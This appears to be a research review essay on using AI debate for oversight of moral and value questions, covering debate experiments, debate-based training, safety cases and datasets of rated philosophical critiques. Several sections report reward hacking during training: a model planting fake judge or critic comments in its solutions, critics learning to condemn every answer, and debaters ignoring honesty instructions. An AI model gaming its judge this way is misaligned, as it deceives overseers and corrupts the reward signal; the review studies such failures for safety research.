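Questions on which the debaters disagree would be a better test of whether sincerity helps. Suppose Alice believes that the teacher should report the student and Bob believes that the teacher should let it go. If the judge simply favors reporting, both debaters will do well when they argue for it. If sincerity helps, Alice will do better than Bob when arguing for reporting, after allowing for any difference in their general skill. Carro and colleagues compared each model's results on the side it believed with its results on the other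 side, which doesn't separate the effect of sincerity from the judge's preference.

The judge's preferences probably don't explain everything. In the sequential debates, o3 and Gemini lost relatively little when they argued against their beliefs, while GPT-4o lost a lot. If only the judge's preferences mattered, the models should have lost similar amounts. GPT-4o may have been bad at arguing for things it didn't believe, or its safety training may have made it defend cheating weakly. A developer could train away either weakness by rewarding the model for winning. The advantage of arguing sincerely also didn't grow with a model's overall skill, unlike the advantage of arguing for the right answer in Khan and colleagues' reading experiment.

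Even if sincerity helps, the judge would learn only what the debater believes. A model's moral beliefs come partly from training on human approval, so some of them may rest on unsound arguments that raters liked. The model would defend those beliefs sincerely too, so debate would tend to confirm the errors.

Treating a debater's beliefs as fixed may also be too simple, at least for people. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) found that law students randomly assigned to one side of a case soon became biased towards it in their predictions. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts both how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe. If arguing for a position can make debaters believe it, they may end up defending it sincerely whether or not it is sound. Carro and colleagues measured the models'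 beliefs only before the debates, so they can't show whether this happened.

#### Better-rated arguments for the losing side

Carro and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. It rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence ($p < 0.0001$ for each), although these arguments tended to lose.

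The researchers suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they caution that it's unclear whether the comparison applies to AI. The subject matter may also be responsible. Someone arguing that a student shouldn't cheat can simply appeal to honesty, whereas someone defending the cheating has to supply reasons and examples. The second argument might look better developed because its conclusion is harder to accept.

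Whatever the cause, this result is a problem for debate. If the ratings are right, the judge often rejected the better-written side, perhaps because it was biased against the conclusion. But an argument can be clear and include supporting evidence and still be unsound. For example, a clear, detailed argument for taking a bribe can rest on a premise that no informed person would accept, in which case the judge was right to reject it. GPT-5-chat may also have been biased toward some answers to the dilemmas. It rated each argument separately from the debate, so it could easily have missed a flaw that the opponent pointed out. No human experts checked its ratings.

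### Models deciding who is to blame

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied a different kind of debate, in which the models try to agree and no judge picks a winner. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the 1,000 out of 3,272 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to decide whether to blame the post's writer, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information.

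In the simultaneous format, two models each gave a verdict with an explanation. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. They were instructed to make finding the correct verdict their first priority and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement.

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict. It initially disagreed with Gemini on 464 dilemmas. Gemini changed its verdict on 412 of them and GPT-4.1 on 6. The two eventually agreed on 290, including at least 284 where they settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict. Against Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on 31 dilemmas, while Claude changed on 282.

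GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient of the three models, clearing the writer in about 80% of its first verdicts, compared with just over half for Claude and Gemini. Debating with GPT-4.1 therefore tended to make the other models more lenient. GPT-4.1 may have argued better, or it may just have been less responsive to the other models' arguments. The verdicts don't distinguish these explanations, and the commenters' opinions can't establish which verdicts were correct, because the researchers chose posts on which people disagreed.

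Results from the second format give some reason to suspect that GPT-4.1 had been stubborn. When the models spoke in turn and later speakers could read earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini became much more likely than Claude to follow the others. If GPT-4.1 had resisted Gemini because its own arguments were better, it is not obvious why speaking second should have made it so ready to agree.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical model. It gives each possible verdict $v$ a score, and a verdict's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that score:

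$$\text{score}(v) = \theta_v + \phi_v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v = \text{own last verdict}] + \gamma_1 n_1(v) + \gamma_2 n_2(v).$$

Here $\theta_v$ is the model's general preference for a verdict, and $\phi_v$ is how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The term $\alpha$ measures inertia, the model's tendency to repeat its previous answer. The last two terms measure conformity, where $n_1(v)$ and $n_2(v)$ count how often the verdict has come up in earlier rounds and in the current one. With invented values of $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma_2 = 1$, having given a verdict before multiplies its odds by about 7.4, and one other model giving it in the current round multiplies them by about 2.7.

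Ideally, only the dilemma and the arguments about it would affect the verdict. Inertia and conformity aren't always mistakes, since a model may keep its verdict for good reasons or change it in response to a convincing explanation. But whether two models write at the same time or in turn has nothing to do with who was at fault in a quarrel, so it shouldn't change the verdict.

The researchers also had a separate model label the values cited in each explanation, choosing up to five from a list of 48 that included honest communication and personal autonomy. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30–60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in agreement, compared with 6–17% in those that never reached agreement. The models may have resolved a real difference over values, or the one that gave way may have adopted the other's reasons along with its verdict.

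### Testing human judges on moral questions

Neither of these AI experiments used human judges. Carro and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing debate experiments had relied on questions with known answers, and they returned to factual questions in their 2026 study of human judges. *The Moral Debater* tested whether the moral framing of computer-generated arguments affected an audience, but did not include a debate before a judge.

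Carro and colleagues propose measuring judges' beliefs and biases before a debate and testing whether the debate reduces the influence of both. Researchers could adapt the method of the 1972 mock trial to do this. In the dispute over whether a city should build a sea barrier or a clinic, they could show half of the judges a moving story about one of the clinic's patients. All the judges would already know how many lives the clinic would save, so the story would add nothing relevant and shouldn't change the verdict.

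Some judges would then read a debate, and others would read a summary by one author containing the same arguments. If the story swayed the debate readers less than the summary readers, debate would have reduced a bias. The researchers would also need to vary which system spoke first and which project each system defended.

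## What training does to debaters and judges

Most experiments so far used debaters that had not been trained to win, so a rare trick would hardly have affected the results. But debate is a training method, and training can make such a trick common. Suppose one debate in a hundred contains a trick that wins 90% of the time, while ordinary arguments win 50%. If each round of training makes a tactic more common in proportion to how often it wins, the trick will appear in about 78% of debates after ten rounds. Proponents of debate hope that opponents will learn to expose it before then.

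Once training ends, the system gives its opening answer without a debate, as Google DeepMind's team notes in a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The success of training therefore depends on whether those answers improve, and the judge's verdicts are only a means to that.

An early success came in 2024, when Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama 3 model to debate stories that the judge couldn't read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the trained debater won 82.5% of debates against the version it started from, and that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training consultants brought no such improvement. The debaters learned to quote about twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters that did well with the judge used in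 training also did well with a second judge ($r = 0.98$). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned one judge's quirks.

The judge was just as accurate after a single turn, before anyone could reply. The study doesn't show whether training helps when nothing is hidden from the judge.

### A critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rates the answers instead of a person. Reward hacking means earning a high rating without doing the task well. The game has four steps:

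1. Alice reads a competition problem and writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice earns $r$, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob earns $1-r$.

One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family plays both parts and learns from both. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, never changes and solves 66.7% of the test problems on its own. Alice's accuracy starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so the judge ends up supervising a model that is better at math than it is. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

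They compared debate with two other kinds of training. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6%. With him it peaked at 74.7%, and training directly on the correct answers brought it to 77.3%. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between having no critic and having the answers.

Two percentage points is a small gain, and it matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell as training continued, even though the judge approved more and more of her solutions, while with Bob it stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't have the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its gains is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

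The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. For a judge that does better than guessing, it combines two gaps. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and let $u$ and $v$ be the shares of its accepted and rejected answers that are right. Then

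$$\text{MCC} = \sqrt{(p-q)(u-v)}.$$

These invented figures show how Alice's reward can rise while her accuracy stays at 75% and the judge gets worse:

| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Late | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.94 | 0.34 |

In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without Bob but stayed stable for much longer with him. Without Bob, Alice learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to her solutions. About 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, Alice didn't learn these tricks, though she still skipped steps.

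The evidence is limited because the researchers pooled four debate runs with different settings, compared them with three runs without a critic, and did only one run with the correct answers. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Some of debate's stability might also come from slower training, since its learning rate was a quarter of the usual one and only half of the examples improved Alice's solutions. However, Alice stopped getting better at beating fixed versions of Bob about 40% of the way through, which looks more like the two reaching a stable balance than like slow, continuing change.

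### What the critic learns

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, all prevented this.

Even with a limit, Bob didn't become honest. His standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, and he argued the same way whether his instructions asked for honesty or for the strongest case against Alice, because the reward overrode the instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she also soon learned to ignore them, because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before.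 This is reassuring about mathematics, but on a value question it means that telling debaters to argue fairly will have little effect if the judge rewards something else.

Bob also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. This occasionally won him a vote but seldom a majority. Ethical questions leave far more room for this tactic. Someone who claims that future people matter as much as present ones could mean several things, and which one they mean sometimes makes a real difference. A judge would find it much harder to tell a quibble from a good objection.

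In a separate test, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the correct answers to reward Bob. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can detect a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge that it is wrong, and a judge with strong moral opinions is probably no easier to convince.

### Better answers from a worse judge

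In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained another pair of debaters on easier mathematics problems. With a weak judge, Alice's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than when training used the correct answers. The judge also became less reliable, rejecting more and more correct solutions as critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh terms. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest.

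Alice improved even though the judge got worse, because her training depends on how much more reward right answers earn than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, it rejects nearly everything, but a right answer still earns Alice more than three times as much as a wrong one. The critic's tactics did no great harm to her accuracy as long as they hurt wrong answers more than right ones.

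On a moral question, harsh critiques might instead do the most damage to answers the judge already dislikes. Alice would then learn to give answers the judge likes, as she would under approval-based training.

The result comes from a single run per setting, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic. The model could also solve most of the problems before training. Google DeepMind's researchers think this made the experiment less realistic than theirs, but their trials without a word limit failed in much the same way.

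### When a critic is worth having

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether adding a critic would make a judge's rewards more accurate, but they did no training. A strong model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution unopposed. The score below is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

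| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

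In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic claimed. These judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, treating the critic's opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

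They suggest that, before relying on a critic, developers test whether the judge checks the critic's claims and whether the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is easy for programs, since a developer can run them. On a moral question, a developer could still test the first condition by reading the judge's reasoning, but would have no way to measure the second.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, they generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then had a judge score every combination. Training would push Alice towards the solution that holds up best against its strongest critique. If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$, that solution is the one that achieves

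$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c).$$

Choosing the best of several random draws imitates the push towards this solution. The top-ranked solution out of 50 comes up 2% of the time with one draw and about 18% of the time with ten.

Two invented essays illustrate what the critic adds. One is eloquent but uses a bad argument to conclude that future people count for less. The other is plainly written but uses a good argument to conclude that they count equally.

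| Essay | Score with no critique | After the strongest critique, fair judge | After the strongest critique, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloquent and unsound | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Plain and sound | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Training favours the eloquent essay when there is no critic, and the plain one when there is a critic and a fair judge. If the judge is reluctant to count future people equally, training favours the eloquent essay again, even though the critic has made the best available objection to it.

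On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but with a critic, selection raised it. On logic puzzles, selection helped even without a critic. Letting Alice reply to the critique improved results on both tasks but worsened them on formal proofs.

Selecting the critic's best attempts made almost no difference, so Arcadia Alignment concludes that an untrained critic was enough on most questions. In early trials, however, Google DeepMind's researchers found that critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than having no critic. The results may differ because of how strongly Alice was optimized. A long training run can teach Alice a trick that works on every problem, which picking the best of ten solutions to one problem can't do. A fixed critic might therefore do well at first and fail once Alice learns to get past it. The main experiment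 also covered only 28 questions, all with checkable answers.

### Objections in 150 words

If critics have to keep to 150 words, it matters whether good philosophical objections fit. Some do. Alice's argument that draining the aquifer wrongs nobody depended on two meanings of "harm", and Bob could answer it like this:

> The first premise is easy to accept only if "harm" means putting someone in a bad condition. The second is true only if "harm" means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Alice has not shown that both premises hold under either meaning.

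That takes 45 words, and it works because the argument has one flaw that Bob can point to. The mathematics critics had a similar task, since they were told to find a single error that changes the answer.

Other objections need more room. If Alice argues by a thousand small steps that enough headaches are worse than a year of torture, Bob may want to reply that each step can be worse than the one before without the last being worse than the first. To make that believable, he has to explain the idea, give a clear example and answer the obvious reply. In 150 words he can do little more than assert it. The mathematics study had a milder version of this problem, and the researchers worried that the limit was keeping Bob from explaining subtle errors.

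A short word limit may also favour common opinions. "Most people would save a patient today over a stranger in 2150" takes twelve words and appeals to a feeling the judge probably already has. Explaining why that feeling might be a poor guide takes many more words.

Dropping the limit would be risky even with human judges, since volume seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A better compromise might be several short turns that each deal with one point, as in the 2019 physics debates. The mathematics study provides a little support for this. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, giving Alice a rebuttal made up for much of the loss. But in the transcripts, Bob often invented quotations, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations.

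### What a safety case assumes about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that has been trained through debate and does research inside an AI company. It depends on four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers nearly all the time, that continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use, and that the remaining errors are too few to do serious harm.

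The sketch explicitly excludes questions that involve value judgments, and it predicts that moral and emotional bias will matter less in AI research than elsewhere. Still, it sets out what someone would have to show to justify relying on debate in ethics.

The second claim needs good human judgment, which Buhl and colleagues divide into two assumptions: people rarely make systematic errors, and the model that stands in for them during training imitates them closely. If people are wrong on at most 3% of the questions that reach them, and the model departs from their answers on at most 2%, the model is wrong on at most 5%. In mathematics, researchers could estimate people's error rate by comparing their judgments with the correct answers. In other fields, Buhl and colleagues propose checking that the judgments look reasonable and avoid known biases. They point out that success in mathematics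 may not carry over, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that it's unclear how low the error rate has to be. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

For a value question, the 3% would have to be the share of judgments that people would give up at reflective equilibrium, which nobody can measure.

The sketch also assumes that an exhaustive debate, in which the two sides raise every argument and every reply, would reach the truth. A judge would rule separately on the end of each line of argument, and might accept in one place that a date of birth is morally irrelevant and in another that people owe more to their contemporaries, without noticing the tension. In reflective equilibrium, by contrast, a person adjusts their judgments to fit one another. Buhl and colleagues raise the related worry that debaters may define a word differently in different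 parts of an argument. Cross-examination can catch this, but the prover-estimator game, on which they base their sketch, can't.

The fourth claim would also be harder to defend in ethics. It depends on harm requiring more bad actions than the agent can take at a low error rate. But moral errors come in clusters. A system could be right on 99% of the questions it is asked and wrong on every one about future people, and a government that asked it about sea barriers would get the same mistake each time. The paper concludes that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, even for AI research.

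### Noticing judge hacking without the answers

In both mathematics studies, the researchers could recognise judge hacking because they knew the correct answers. On moral questions, a developer training Alice without a critic would see her reward go up and might take it for progress. With a critic, the rewards tend to level off, which is no easier to interpret because both sides can still be changing how they argue.

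The studies also scored only Alice's final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counted as a success. On a value question, the reasoning is what people can at least partly check, and nobody has yet shown that debate training improves it.

Google DeepMind's team suggests using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the correct answers. If the weaker judge approved more and more answers while the stronger model didn't, the developer would have reason to suspect hacking. This should catch tricks that work only on weak judges, but not an appeal to a moral prejudice that both models picked up from similar training data. A stronger model also isn't necessarily closer to the truth about ethics.

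Another possibility, which Wells and colleagues mention, is to test the judge occasionally on questions with known answers. There is some reason to think this would catch tricks that work on many subjects. When Google DeepMind's researchers trained on a fifth of their problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions. So if debaters learned on moral questions that long or emphatic critiques win, they would probably use them on mathematics too, and the test would expose them. But if debaters learned to flatter the judge's opinions about future people, they couldn't use that on a mathematics problem, and the judge would pass the test.

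Readers can also detect hacking from the transcripts, even without knowing the correct answers. They can notice that the judge's evaluations are getting shorter, that Alice has started posing as the judge, or that Bob no longer concedes anything. These signs are crude, though, and a well-written appeal to a prejudice might show none of them.

A developer could also plant known flaws in a set of moral arguments, by changing the meaning of a word partway through half of them, and measure at intervals during training how well the judge separates the altered arguments from the originals. The Matthews coefficient would work here too, with "flawed" in place of "wrong". A falling score would show that the judge was missing more flaws or raising more false alarms, and the developer wouldn't need to know the right answers to the moral questions. But planted flaws may be easier to spot than the ones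 debaters would find for themselves. The originals may also have flaws, so someone would have to check them first, and experts may disagree about which arguments are sound.

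## Scoring philosophical arguments without an agreed conclusion

Two ethicists can disagree about whether future people matter as much as present ones and still agree that a particular objection fails. If such agreement is common, researchers could test debate on value questions without knowing which conclusion is right. They would check whether debate helps judges tell good arguments from bad ones, which requires a way to score arguments.

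### A collection of rated objections

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 442 texts that each take a position on a subject such as ethics, decision theory, politics or AI safety. They added 951 critiques, about half of them by language models, and had specialists rate how good each critique was. The collection has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, as reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

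The project assumes that judging an argument about a philosophical question is easier than answering the question. For example, utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. One objection is that the theory breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. Someone with no settled view of utilitarianism can still see that this objection has little force against an author who defended the theory only for finite cases.

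Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it argues |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing (0 is best) |
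| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The product of a critique's strength and centrality estimates how much of the position it refutes. Appeals to authority add no strength, so a critic gains nothing by pointing out that most philosophers disagree. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. An objection to only one meaning of "harm" in the aquifer argument would therefore score poorly, while one that covered both meanings could score well.

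### Scoring one critique

One position in the collection claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. A better critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the first critique an overall score of 0 and the second a 1. Two other raters gave almost the same scores.

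Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. Its response acknowledged that the premise describes a belief, but still treated the "ought" inside the belief as enough to spoil the argument. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion after little reasoning.

They measure such mistakes in two ways. The first compares all the ratings. Writing $\Delta$ for the absolute difference between the model's score and the expert's, the loss is

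$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{strength}\times\text{centrality}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}}.$$

If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight. Cooper and Opus 4 both gave the bad critique full marks for centrality, clarity and keeping to a single issue, and neither found any dead weight. But Cooper gave it 0 for strength and 0 for correctness, while Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and 1. Its loss is therefore

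$$0.5(0.9) + 0.2(0.9) + 0.1(1) = 0.73.$$

The other measure tests only whether the model ranks two critiques of the same position in the right order. A model that ranks them wrongly loses the difference between the expert's overall scores, and a model that ties them loses half that. A model would lose a full point for preferring the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to the good one, but only 0.02 for reversing two critiques that Cooper scored 0.45 and 0.43.

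| Model | Average ranking loss | Average loss over all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |

Random ratings have a ranking loss of 0.173. GPT-5's loss was slightly less than half of that, and GPT-4.1 nano did no better than random. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

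These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines this test with two others and has an estimated achievable maximum of about 91 points. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6.

### How far the raters agree

On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's. Two other experts' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. The experts therefore share some judgment that GPT-5, the best model of the time, did not fully reproduce.

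To find out why they sometimes disagreed, four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them. They then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. The raters' average losses against the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The raters may have converged partly for social reasons, so the earlier figures are the safer guide to how much experts agree.

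Most large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and the raters could usually resolve them. They also agreed closely on the strength of one critique, even though some of them accepted its conclusion and others rejected it. This is the most direct evidence that people can score an argument without agreeing on its conclusion, but the paper reports it only briefly. A stronger test would deliberately recruit raters with opposing views.

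In one case, raters still disagreed after discussing a critique of a view about freedom. The view is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it seems odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique works only for readers who share that intuition, and not all the raters did.

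A rating doesn't always show whether a critique survives objections. In another dispute, one position holds that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique of this position is that the selected child would not otherwise have existed, so nobody is worse off. Alice defended draining the aquifer in the same way. Many people find this reasoning plausible at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The raters couldn't always agree on whether to score the critique as it stood or in light of those objections. In a debate, an opponent could raise the objections, and the judge would have to decide whether the critique survives them.

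### Depending on one main rater

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the original collection, and the ranking of models uses her ratings alone. A model that scores well therefore agrees with Cooper, which is good evidence of philosophical judgment only if her judgment is good.

Using Cooper's scores as the reference probably matters little on most critiques, because the other experts' scores are fairly close to hers. It matters more when a critique appeals to intuition. If a model gave the critique about freedom the same scores as the rater Chi Nguyen did, its loss against Cooper would be about 0.31, well above GPT-5's average, even though two other experts were closer to Nguyen than to Cooper.

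The index now compares models with the average of the experts' overall ratings, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the correlation. This only partly solves the problem, because the 1,461 critiques have 2,140 ratings in total. More than half must therefore have only one rating, nearly always Cooper's.

Adding raters from the same circle wouldn't remove their shared biases. Four of the six original raters are authors of the paper, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. If most of the raters found it intuitive that a person's date of birth doesn't matter, they might score an objection to that view too low and take their agreement as confirmation. A debate experiment would do better to use critiques that raters with opposing moral views agree should score near 0 or near 1. The raters in this project also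 found mid-range scores the hardest to justify.

### Soundness or polish?

If a model could rate arguments reliably, researchers could score thousands of debates cheaply. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches about controversial topics. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

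The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, but tended to give them lower scores. One of the best, Qwen-72B, gave speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The model may have been too harsh, or people may have been too forgiving of speeches that sounded fluent but made little sense. The ratings don't show which, because a single score combines style, relevance, accuracy and the strength of the arguments.

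Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write two speeches on each of the 76 topics. All five model judges, chosen for how closely they had matched people's rankings, rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of the expert debaters. People did not rate the new speeches, so this result shows only what the models preferred.

The researchers suspect that style contributed to GPT-4.1's higher scores. Its speeches have clear paragraphs, an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches are transcripts of recordings. The researchers could have tested this by having a model tidy up the transcripts without changing the arguments, then seeing how much of GPT-4.1's lead remained. The speeches also had no opponent, so even perfect ratings couldn't show which arguments would hold up against a reply. GPT-5-chat's favourable ratings of the arguments that debaters wrote against their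 own beliefs have the same limitation.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which used Cooper's collection, provides better evidence about polish. The project trained a mid-sized model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict the experts' scores, and tested it on 100 critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower and that were not in its training data. Before training, the model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the AI-written critiques but only 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

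The untrained model may have mistaken fluent writing for good argument. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team that built the collection had favoured AI-written critiques that were hard for model judges to rate. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the trained model hadn't just memorised phrases. It could still have relied on cues that rewording doesn't remove.

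A judge that rates existing critiques well might still fail when a debater trains against it. The researchers who built the judge expect reward hacking to be a major challenge if anyone uses it as a source of reward. For example, a debater might learn that the judge overrates any objection that accuses an argument of assuming its conclusion. The bad critique fooled Opus 4 in roughly this way.

### Do we know what good philosophy is?

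All these scores assume that expert raters can recognise good philosophical reasoning. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy on LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt this in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. He describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no other established method for answering them. When someone proposes a new way to multiply numbers, mathematicians can prove that it works because they know what a correct product is. Nobody has a comparable account of what makes philosophical reasoning correct. If so, we can't tell whether debate, expert rating or any other procedure leads towards the right answers or only towards answers that people like us find convincing.

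Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* holds that a good long-term future requires people to get many hard philosophical questions right. If AI systems help to answer them, a flaw in how we judge philosophical arguments could affect all the answers at once.

Disagreement among professional philosophers gives the objection some support. Walker (2022) argues that in many philosophical disputes, a certain kind of sceptic can be sure of having more accurate beliefs than the average philosopher. For example, if philosophers divide evenly among four incompatible theories, at most a quarter of them are right, while someone who rejected all four would be right about at least three. So the experts who rate arguments may belong to a profession in which most members are wrong about the conclusions.

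The best reply is that people can recognise particular mistakes without a general account of correct reasoning. People could spot a bad inference long before anyone wrote down the rules of logic, and nobody needs a theory of philosophy to see that the first premise about Aunt Dahlia only reports a belief. Cooper's raters agreed on most critiques and could usually say what had caused their disagreements, which supports this reply. Philosophers also often accept that an argument against their own view is serious.

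Another reply is to aim lower. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* aims for AI systems that do philosophy as humans do it. Careful human judgment is a reasonable measure of that, even if nobody can prove that it leads to the truth. Dai could answer that we don't know how to evaluate human philosophy. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* tries to give an account of how to evaluate it, but a test based on that account would be only as trustworthy as the account itself.

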